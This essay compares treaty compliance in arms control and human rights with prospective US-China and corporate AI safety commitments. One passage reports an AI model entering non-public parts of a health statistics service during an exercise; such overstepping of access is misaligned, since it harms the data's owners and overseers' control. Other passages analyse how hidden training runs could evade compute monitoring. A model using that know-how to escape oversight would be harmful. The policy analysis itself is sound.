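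The simplest form of retaliation is reciprocity, in which one side responds to a breach by dropping its own side of the deal. Suppose a government would gain 30 units of benefit from building a banned weapon undetected, but would lose 50 if its rival found out and built the weapon too. At a 20 percent chance of discovery, cheating gains the government 14 units on average. At 50 percent it loses 10, and the break-even point is 37.5 percent. Reciprocity doesn't work this way for human rights treaties, because a government can't punish another government for torture by torturing its own citizens.

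Reputation is a second reason to comply, since a government that breaks one agreement may find it harder to get the next. The political scientists George Downs and Michael Jones questioned the strength of this effect in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002). They argued that a state has several reputations, so a government that neglects a costly environmental treaty may still be a reliable trading partner. The Cold War offers some support for their view. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, although Washington had for four years accused Moscow of breaking another arms treaty. But the INF Treaty included unusually intrusive inspections, so the Soviet record may have affected the terms more than Washington's willingness to sign.

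### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The treaty in dispute was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. A nationwide defence would need large inland radars to guide its interceptors, and such radars take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards. It exempted radars that track objects in space.

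In 1983 US satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press clipping in the CIA's files, puts it more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointing northeast, across Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration first called it "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM Treaty, and dropped the "almost certainly" in 1985.

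Moscow chose the Krasnoyarsk site to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov. A lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred the cheaper inland site, with the cover story that the radar was for space tracking, and did not foresee serious trouble. Moscow probably meant to keep the treaty when it signed, so this was a later breach rather than a bad-faith commitment.

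American hardliners took the radar as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Their charge was easy to dismiss as hostility to arms control until defenders of the treaty, including its chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, and the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, agreed that the radar broke it.

In private, Soviet officials conceded the point. Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards, according to a note published by George Washington University. Another Soviet paper in the university's collection lists possible bargains. Moscow could freeze work on the radar if Washington did the same at its own disputed radars in Britain. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment if both sides promised to stay in the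 ABM Treaty for ten years.

By July 1988 Moscow was publicly offering to dismantle the radar, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. In return, it wanted the United States to promise to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, which would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile defence. The United States refused to make concessions in exchange for the correction of a violation. After the treaty's five-yearly review that August, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1988) recorded the American complaint that Moscow had attached "unacceptable demands".

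Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze then proposed turning the site into an international space centre that American experts would help run, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Washington still wanted the radar destroyed. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'", with each side determined not to back down.

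In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would take down the radar without conditions, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). He wanted a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and the radar stood in its way. In October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station had been an "open violation" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Dismantling began in 1990, and the two presidents signed the new treaty, START, in July 1991.

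The concession was fairly small. The radar was unfinished, and an enemy could have destroyed it quickly in a war. The United States had also pressed the charge for six years with little result, until a Soviet leader wanted something that the radar was blocking. But without a clear treaty breach to cite, Washington would have had trouble getting Moscow to demolish a building on its own territory while offering nothing in return.

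### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, but its commitment looks clearly insincere. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, writes in *Biohazard* that the country began a twenty-year expansion of its biological weapons work just as it endorsed the convention. The work centred on Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

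The programme was hard to recognise from outside. Vaccine and weapons factories both grow microbes in tanks, and the convention permits work on dangerous germs for protective or peaceful purposes. Whether such work is allowed depends on its purpose and the quantities produced, and the convention provides for no routine inspections.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto on the Council, and Washington never took the case there.

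In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain. He described a secret programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. Officials at first treated his information with caution, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), but in 1991 Prime Minister John Major used it to confront Gorbachev, reportedly saying, "We've got the goods on you!"

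London and Washington had kept the matter private until then, and had sent experts to visit four of the institutes in January 1991. They seem to have feared that a public scandal would weaken Gorbachev while they were negotiating with him on other subjects. The Americans had used START to press Moscow about the radar, but the treaty also gave them a reason to keep quiet about the biological weapons.

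Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, told Western leaders about the Soviet biological weapons programme in January 1992 (on the 29th, according to FAS) and issued a decree banning such work. He had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax leak, and he now needed Western aid. Alibek defected later that year and supplied more detail. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which describes a 900-page study, Russian officials acknowledged the programme only briefly, and historians still can't say why Moscow wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Western officials still doubt that Russia complies.

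### Why one charge succeeded sooner

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Biopreparat |
|---|---|---|
| Could a rival see the breach? | Yes, from space, within the year of its discovery as a building site | Hardly, because the sites could pass as civilian |
| What did the rule depend on? | The radar's position and direction | The purpose of the work |
| Where could a rival complain? | A standing US-Soviet commission and reviews every five years | The Security Council, where Moscow had a veto |
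| What could a rival offer or withhold? | START, and restraint in its own missile defence | Little of the same kind, because the US had given up biological weapons in 1969 |

Two cases can't show which of the four differences mattered most, since all of them favoured the same side. Visibility was probably the most important. Once Pasechnik talked, the two Western governments could press Moscow even though the rule was vague and there was no working forum. Having something to trade was probably second, because Gorbachev gave up the radar for the sake of START.

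The treaty's rule on radar location was precise, so Moscow could not rely on its usual defence. Soviet officials could argue for years that other equipment, such as their air defences, did not break the treaty, but the radar was inland, whatever their intentions.

The forum contributed least to the radar's removal, which the two countries' leaders and foreign ministers brought about. It was more useful in unclear cases. According to Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most of the problems the United States raised fell into grey areas, and the two sides settled some of them with agreed statements, for example on what counted as testing equipment "in ABM mode".

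### What Washington and Beijing could cite today

Some AI promises resemble human rights treaties, and others resemble arms agreements. If a French ministry used a biased algorithm in breach of the Council of Europe convention, China would lose nothing. If China secretly trained a model that could break into American power grids, the United States would be in danger, and China might be too if it lost control of the model. Both governments therefore have a motive to watch each other for dangerous models, but they have far fewer promises about such models to cite against each other.

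ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the US and China already see each other as the problem. Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to copy the abilities of American models, and Beijing replies that the US wants to monopolize the industry. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development and continued chip restrictions on China, the Chinese foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering".

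The most prominent of these charges concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In April 2026 the White House issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of doing this to American models through thousands of fake accounts, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). The White House was alleging theft, which it could object to even if China had never signed an AI declaration.

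In September 2026, the two governments promised only to establish an incident channel, and neither published text requires them to use it. Neither text defines an incident, and Mercer (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Each government could accuse the other of failing to set up the channel, but would struggle to prove that the other's silence broke the agreement.

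OpenAI has reported that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, but that it found no evidence the model had accessed patients' records. If a Chinese company's model did the same to an American agency, Washington would expect a call. Beijing could answer that an accident with no stolen records was not serious. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a worse outcome, in which one side mistakes a technical failure for an attack because the two have no shared criteria.

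Other subjects are on the agenda. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Governments can exchange such practices without committing to any testing.

Washington has something to trade, because China wants advanced chips. But Washington kept chip export controls out of the talks on the incident channel, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and it tightened the controls in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If the restrictions remain whatever Beijing does about AI safety, they give it no reason to keep a safety promise. They may also be losing their value as a bargaining tool. AsiaOne reports that, according to Bessent, China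 had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, as it tried to develop its own.

### What either side could detect

A future agreement might limit the computing power used to train a model. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. It argues that the ban could be enforced because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could trace through a concentrated supply chain.

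Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, the largest data centres take a long time to build and show up clearly on satellite images. They also draw as much power as a city. A developer could break the proposed limit with far less. An H200 chip performs up to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. With their servers and cooling, they would need roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large office building, and would not stand out on satellite images.

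The developer could also split the chips among ten sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main weakness of excluding small clusters from monitoring, because progress in distributed training may let several of them do the work of a large one. If better methods also halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years 125 chips could do what 1,000 do now. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the size limit, and more buildings would come under suspicion.

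*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. To find hidden facilities, six include satellite imagery, five include power monitoring and five include whistleblower protections. The paper notes that the proposals overlap heavily and do not assess whether their measures would still work as the threshold shrinks. The history of Biopreparat suggests giving whistleblowers priority, since American satellites could photograph Soviet laboratories for years but a single institute director revealed what was in them.

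Declared data centres pose a different problem, since the same chips can train a new model or answer questions from users of an old one. A rule that allows the second activity and bans the first depends on what the chips are doing, much as the biological weapons convention depends on what a laboratory is for. Researchers are trying to make that difference measurable:

- *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already report to tell training from other work, and tests the method against operators who try to disguise what they are doing.
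- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current flowing into an H200, including in trials where training was hidden among ordinary use.

Both methods need the suspect government to cooperate, because somebody has to attach the sensor or pass on the readings. A government that planned to cheat could tamper with either or use chips it had never declared.

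*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, such as counting chips, as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It reports that the highest level of auditing, designed to catch an operator who is actively deceiving the auditors, is not yet feasible. Limits on research would be even harder to check, since a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and files. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying such limits, some aimed at covert projects.

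Governments may refuse even effective inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring close enough to prove compliance can also reveal a state's weaknesses to its enemy. An inspector who examined an American laboratory's training logs could learn how to build its next model. Power-sensor readings might be easier to accept because they reveal less, but that also makes them weaker evidence of compliance.

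### When an accusation becomes an excuse

A government that accuses a rival of breaking a promise may find the violation more useful than its remedy. For years, Reagan's officials cited the Krasnoyarsk radar to argue that Soviet cheating compelled the United States to build its own missile defence. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that this rationale vanished when Shevardnadze admitted the violation. The United States still left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when it wanted defences against other countries.

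The INF Treaty shows that a well-founded charge can serve the same purpose. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and Russia replied that the missile's range was too short to break the treaty. In February 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw, and Moscow followed. Michael Krepon, writing on Arms Control Wonk, suspects that the Russian General Staff had wanted its missiles back since Gorbachev gave them up, and that Trump's readiness to leave let Moscow share the blame. He calls this speculative, but it would explain why neither side tried very hard to save the treaty.

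Careless accusations also weaken the reason to comply. In the earlier example, a government with a 50 percent chance of discovery lost 10 on average by cheating, so it did better to comply. If complying carried a one in four chance of a false accusation that ended the agreement and left it 50 worse off, it would lose 12.5 on average by complying and would do better to cheat.

False or exaggerated charges of cheating are a serious risk with AI, because the evidence of a hidden training run would probably be an intelligence report that outsiders couldn't check. The political incentive already exists, since Trump has argued that regulating AI would help China, and at the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government that regretted an AI agreement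 could accuse its rival of cheating and leave before anyone could test the claim.

Negotiators could make this harder by requiring an accuser to request an inspection before it suspends its own obligations. The inspectors would have to arrive within days, since a developer can delete logs and move chips much faster than Moscow could have moved a radar. If the accused state refused them entry, the refusal would be a breach that anyone could see, whatever was in the building.

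## How signatories empty a promise or leave it

A government that finds a promise inconvenient can draft the text loosely before anyone signs, exempt itself from particular clauses when it joins, comply only on paper, reinterpret the text later, or withdraw. These methods are listed roughly from hardest to easiest for critics to spot and campaign against.

### Loopholes in the text

Vague wording and exemptions are hard to attack because every signatory agreed to them. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares escape clauses and similar devices to insurance, because governments join more readily and accept stricter terms if they know they can adjust their obligations later. But if a clause is too easy to invoke, members will use it whenever compliance is awkward, and sincere members will put less effort into a treaty they expect others to evade.

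World trade law shows how broadly a country can use a security exemption. In wartime and some other circumstances, a member of the World Trade Organization may take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. In 2018 the United States used this clause to justify tariffs on steel, including steel from its allies. A panel ruled in December 2022 that there had been no emergency of the kind the clause requires. The United States replied that the panel had no authority to judge American security. It then appealed to a body that had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments, and the tariffs stayed.

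The Council of Europe's AI convention could be used in a similar way. It exempts activities that protect a party's national security interests but does not appoint anyone to decide which activities qualify. A government that tested a dangerous model for its intelligence service could claim the exemption, and no other party could take the question to a court.

### Reservations

A reservation is easier to see, because the state files it in writing when it joins. McKibben and Western (2018), in *‘Reserved Ratification’*, compiled states' reservations to human rights treaties registered with the United Nations. They argue that leaders whose policies conflict with a treaty use reservations to block the challenges they foresee. Which reservations they choose depends on their policies and their relations with the legislature and the courts. On this logic, a president who faces independent judges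 will exclude the clauses those judges could enforce, while a dictator who controls the judges will worry more about foreign inquiries.

*Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer 2005) sets out the rival view that reservations come mostly from countries that take human rights seriously and want to be exact about what they accept. Each view may be right about some states. A reservation alone is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and critics have to look at what it excludes.

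A reservation can also become a loophole its drafters never planned. The United States ratified the torture convention in 1994 with a reservation that limited "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" to what the US Constitution already prohibits. In January 2005 Alberto Gonzales, the nominee for attorney general, told senators that the ban therefore did not protect foreigners held abroad. The Senate had approved the reservation in 1990, long before the CIA had secret prisons for terrorism suspects. In December 2005 Congress extended the ban to foreigners held abroad.

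Other governments can object to a reservation, and the signer sometimes withdraws it. Pakistan ratified the civil and political rights covenant in 2010 but refused to let the covenant's expert committee review its conduct. Australia and many European governments objected, Amnesty International campaigned, and Pakistan withdrew the refusal in 2011. Pakistan was also seeking easier access to the EU market at the time, so the objections may not have been the main reason.

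The AI convention allows no reservations except one for federal states. Governments that wanted exemptions had to negotiate them into the text, where they apply to every party and nobody can object to them afterwards.

### Token institutions and empty reports

A government can create an institution that looks like compliance and give it no power. In June 1990 Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, set up a national human rights commission inside the interior ministry, days before he and President George H. W. Bush endorsed talks on free trade. The commission could only make recommendations. But it gained a place in the constitution in 1992 and full independence from the executive in 1999. Mexico was becoming more democratic over the same years, which may explain the commission's growth better than its original design does.

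Reporting offers an easier way to comply on paper. The torture convention requires a first report within a year of joining and another every four years. By the end of 2017, 25 of its 162 parties had never sent the first one, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 parties were overdue on a later report. Creamer and Simmons (2019), who give these figures in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, also found that autocracies often submit reports that whitewash their record, while democracies tend to admit shortcomings. New democracies were less likely to report, but the reports they did submit were unusually good.

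The problem extends beyond human rights. Members of the Paris climate agreement had to submit new national plans by February 2025. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by that September.

Nevertheless, Creamer and Simmons found that repeated reporting was followed by better conduct. They studied 154 parties to the torture convention from 1988 to 2014, using Fariss's corrected scores for repression. Because governments that submit to review may differ from those that don't, Creamer and Simmons estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in a given year, based on its wealth, population, institutions and past conduct. They gave extra weight to unexpected cases, such as a poor dictatorship that underwent review when its record made that unlikely.

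A single review made little difference, but each additional one was associated with a score about 0.235 standard deviations higher two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while President Néstor Kirchner was purging the police and the army.

The estimate is fairly fragile. If the reviewed countries were better by 0.1 for reasons nobody measured, the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Fariss's scores also depend heavily on records of mass killing, which a committee on torture is unlikely to influence much. Creamer and Simmons expect the process to work less well in stable autocracies, where campaigners face the greatest risks. Many insincere signers are stable autocracies.

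Their explanation is that even a dishonest report gives critics an occasion to challenge the government. The committee typically receives more than five rival accounts, mostly from campaign groups, for every government report, and its members use them to question officials in person. It has also begun to review some countries that send no report, so a government can no longer be sure of avoiding review by not reporting. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, identify four ways in which reporting can improve conduct: officials absorb the norms, officials learn how to meet them, campaigners mobilise, and the committee's conclusions develop the law. The first two probably require some goodwill from the government, but campaigners and lawyers can use the process without it.

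### New readings of old words

Helfer lists self-interpretation among the informal ways states loosen a treaty without changing its text. While the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at Krasnoyarsk, it was trying to reinterpret that treaty itself. The treaty banned developing and testing space-based missile defences. In October 1985 the administration announced that the ban did not cover technologies invented after 1972, such as lasers, which Reagan's missile defence plan needed.

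Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and concluded that it did not support the new reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that the old reading prohibited. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that presidents must interpret the treaty as the Senate had understood it when voting. The Clinton administration returned to the old reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1993.

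Reinterpretation is harder to resist when it stays secret. In August 2002, US Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death. Interrogators relied on this advice for almost two years before it leaked in June 2004, and the department withdrew it within weeks of the leak.

An AI company that wrote its own rules can reinterpret them even more easily, because no legislative record shows what the words originally meant. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards, the company could answer with its own account of what its framework was meant to require.

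### Withdrawal

A state that leaves a treaty has to announce it, but often has to do little more. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that 60 percent had an exit clause, and most of these required advance notice, usually of twelve or six months. Few required a state to give reasons for leaving. Finke calculates that a four-month notice period would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in the data, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice.

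In 2012, Turkey became the first country to ratify the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan withdrew Turkey by decree on 20 March 2021, and the exit took effect on 1 July. His office claimed that people trying to normalise homosexuality had hijacked the convention. Thousands of women protested and many sued, but in 2022 Turkey's highest administrative court upheld the decree.

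On 3 April 2025, hours after Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, landed in Budapest, Hungary announced that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The court had issued a warrant for his arrest, which Hungary had a duty to carry out as a member. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said the court had become political. Hungary gave formal notice on 2 June 2025, to take effect a year later. That September the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger said they were leaving at once and called the court an instrument of neocolonial repression, although its statute requires a year's written notice.

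Such exits could mean that the treaty was always empty and leaving changed nothing, or that it had begun to constrain the government. A government may leave because staying has become harder or because leaving has become more attractive, and the best clue is what happened shortly before the exit. Hungary ratified the Rome Statute in 2001 and never made it part of national law, but in 2025 the treaty required it to arrest a visiting leader. Rodrigo Duterte gave notice of the Philippines' withdrawal five weeks after a prosecutor began examining his drug war. In Turkey, the convention's demands hadn't obviously grown, and the main domestic law protecting women from violence stayed in force. But leaving had become more attractive because Erdoğan was courting religious conservatives who hated the convention.

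North Korea is a harder test because it probably joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty insincerely. It joined in December 1985 under pressure from Moscow, which had offered it nuclear power reactors. The treaty gave it 18 months to agree to inspections, but it took more than six years. The promise looks empty up to that point, but inspectors arrived in 1992, and their samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty.

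The timing suggests that the inspections had begun to constrain North Korea. It suspended its notice that June, after talks with the United States and one day before the exit would have taken effect. In 1994 it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. That bargain collapsed in late 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of its original notice remained. Finke reports that it cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the agency, and that many parties still don't recognise the exit. In October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

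North Korea's promise under the treaty had little effect for six years. Inspections then made it burdensome, and the government could use the threat to leave to bargain for concessions. The treaty was restrictive enough to make the government want to leave, and it probably delayed the bomb by some years but didn't prevent it.

North Korea also tried to leave the civil and political rights covenant in August 1997, days after a UN human rights body had criticised it. The covenant has no exit clause, and the UN secretary-general replied that withdrawal would need the consent of every other party. In 2000 North Korea sent the committee that monitors the covenant a report more than twelve years overdue. The government had gone back to answering questions about its commitments, though its people gained nothing visible from this.

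### How much notice an AI agreement should require

Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI training let members withdraw on four months' notice. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

A short notice period also helps a government leave a treaty before its own courts or voters can stop it. South Africa gave notice of leaving the International Criminal Court on 19 October 2016. On 22 February 2017 its High Court ruled that the government should have asked parliament first, and the government cancelled the withdrawal. If the notice period had been four months, South Africa would have been out three days before the ruling. The Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, gave notice in November 2016 and lost an election the next month, and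 his successor cancelled the withdrawal in February. The AI convention requires only about three months' notice, the same as the treaty Turkey left.

Many investment treaties go on protecting existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after they end, according to Helfer. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors keep their access to data centres built before a government left. A government that left to hide something would then gain less, though it could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did.

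### Retreats from AI promises

Governments and companies have already backed away from AI promises, mostly without breaking any.

| What was promised | What changed | Reason given | Cost to the promiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023: developers must report on their largest models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | It hindered American innovation | No penalty, but the government lost a source of information |
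| Bletchley and Seoul texts, 2023–24: the US would cooperate on severe risks and work on shared thresholds | The US refused to sign in Paris in 2025, then endorsed a looser text in New Delhi in 2026 | Fear of excessive regulation | None visible |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023: no release of a model whose risk stays high after safeguards | Since April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Rivals could change the level of risk | Criticism, including from former staff |
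| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to do this regardless of its rivals | A lone pause would leave less careful developers ahead | Criticism in the press and from safety advocates |

President Biden signed the executive order two days before the Bletchley summit, so the American delegation had a domestic measure to show. The order required reports on the training and safety testing of models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Bletchley Declaration did not mention the order, so no other government could call the revocation a breach of the declaration. The clearest loss was to the US government, which by June 2026 wanted early access to new models and had to rely on a voluntary framework to get it.

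The United States signed in New Delhi but did not reverse its retreat. The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The US may have lost influence by not signing in Paris, but nobody has shown that it lost trade, aid or access to later talks as a result.

OpenAI promised to use its new exception only after confirming that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying its usage policies would deal with the problem. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has promised regular public reports on risk.

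Both companies blame competition, much as governments do when they leave arms treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Competition is a real pressure, and a company that believed its pledge in 2023 could sincerely think it useless three years later, but a company that never meant to stop would give the same reason.

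On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The timing is some evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid having to meet the original standard, but a company also has an innocent reason to check a rule closely just before first using it.

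*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, including American sentencing software, medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act. Rost rates the institutional design of frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six, partly because companies can amend them without outside approval.

California has made such revisions easier to see. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission, even to weaken the framework. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

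## How far the human rights record carries over to AI agreements

Most of the evidence on insincere promises comes from governments that kept mistreating their own people. A government that hid a dangerous training run would threaten people in other countries, the danger would come much sooner, and a company might be doing the training. Some of these differences make it easier to hold a government to an AI promise, and others make it harder.

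| | Human rights treaties | AI safety agreements | Which way it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Mostly the signer's own people | Potentially people in every country | For AI agreements |
| Who can see a breach? | Victims, families, neighbours | A few engineers and officials; satellites, for the largest sites | Against |
| Do rivals gain from policing it? | Rarely | Yes, if the breach endangers them | For, with a catch about retaliation |
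| Is the violator a state or a firm? | Usually the state | Often a firm under the state's laws | Depends on the state |
| How fast does harm come? | From the first day, but it continues for years | Possibly within months, and it may be irreversible | Strongly against |

### Victims, witnesses and rivals

The victims of a police state mostly live in it and can do little to punish it. A dangerous AI model could hurt people anywhere, so governments with intelligence services, and with chips or money to withhold, have their own reasons to object. But the harm is only predicted, people disagree about whether a given model is dangerous at all, and many of them profit from it in the meantime. Voters do worry about AI, but worry about jobs gives them no particular reason to care whether another country has reported a training run. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary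 promises*, cites a June 2026 survey in which 71 percent of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

Unlike torture, a hidden training run may have no unwilling witness, but it does need chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, but it looked only for large sites, and an intelligence service would find more. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

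According to the same paper, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (some 10,000 chips) but may miss smaller ones. At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which Biden's executive order required reports, would take them about 290 days. A higher limit therefore makes breaches easier to detect, but it also permits more dangerous models.

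Rivals have more reason to police AI promises than human rights promises, because a breach of an AI promise puts them in more danger. They policed each other's promises in the Cold War for the same reason. Agreements on dangerous AI models resemble disarmament agreements in this respect. In disarmament, according to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, every state has an interest in every other state's compliance, which is why independent inspection matters so much.

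Retaliation in kind, the usual punishment, may work badly for AI agreements. A retaliatory tariff at least protects some of a country's own producers, but answering a hidden training run with another one adds to the danger the country complained about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which special hardware on AI chips lets states verify each other's compliance. If one state cheats, the others would probably stop verifying and complying too, which would make the world more dangerous for all of them. A threat to retaliate in kind isn't very credible if the main danger is that a model escapes human control, though it is more credible if the danger is that the cheater gains a military advantage.

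Companies also complicate AI agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers compare the two technologies, lists the large role of private actors among the reasons to doubt that an AI agency could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. Company staff can resign or speak out, and a sincere government can license, inspect and fine its companies, but an insincere one can have a company do the forbidden work and deny knowing about it, much as Moscow hid weapons research inside a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

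A government can also endorse companies' promises to police themselves. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, which President Trump also signed. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can punish a breach. Critics can quote it against both the companies and the president, but they have nowhere to file a complaint.

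### How long the levers take

Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell about 14 years after the Helsinki Final Act, and historians still dispute how much it contributed. About ten years passed between Chile's ratification of the torture convention and the British rulings against Augusto Pinochet, and more than 13 between the Philippines' ratification of the Rome Statute and Rodrigo Duterte's arrest. Frontier AI moves much faster. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are only about seven months behind the best American ones.

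Suppose the chance that at least one lever works against a signer is the same every year, p. The chance that none works for T years running is (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>, so the chance that at least one works within T years is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>.

If p is 5 percent, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance is 51 percent within 14 years but only 14 percent within three. For the chance to reach 51 percent within three years, p would have to be about 21 percent.

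Nobody knows how often levers work against insincere signers, and we can't estimate this from the three historical cases, since they were chosen because a lever worked or may have worked. If levers worked against only 3 of every 100 insincere signers within 14 years, the yearly chance would be about 0.2 percent, and the chance within three years would be less than 1 percent.

A constant rate also overstates the chance in the early years. Pinochet and Duterte had both left the presidency before they were arrested, and rulers seldom lose power in the year they sign an agreement. If no lever could work for the first five years, and the yearly chance then rose to 7 percent, the chance would be zero within three years but still 48 percent within 14.

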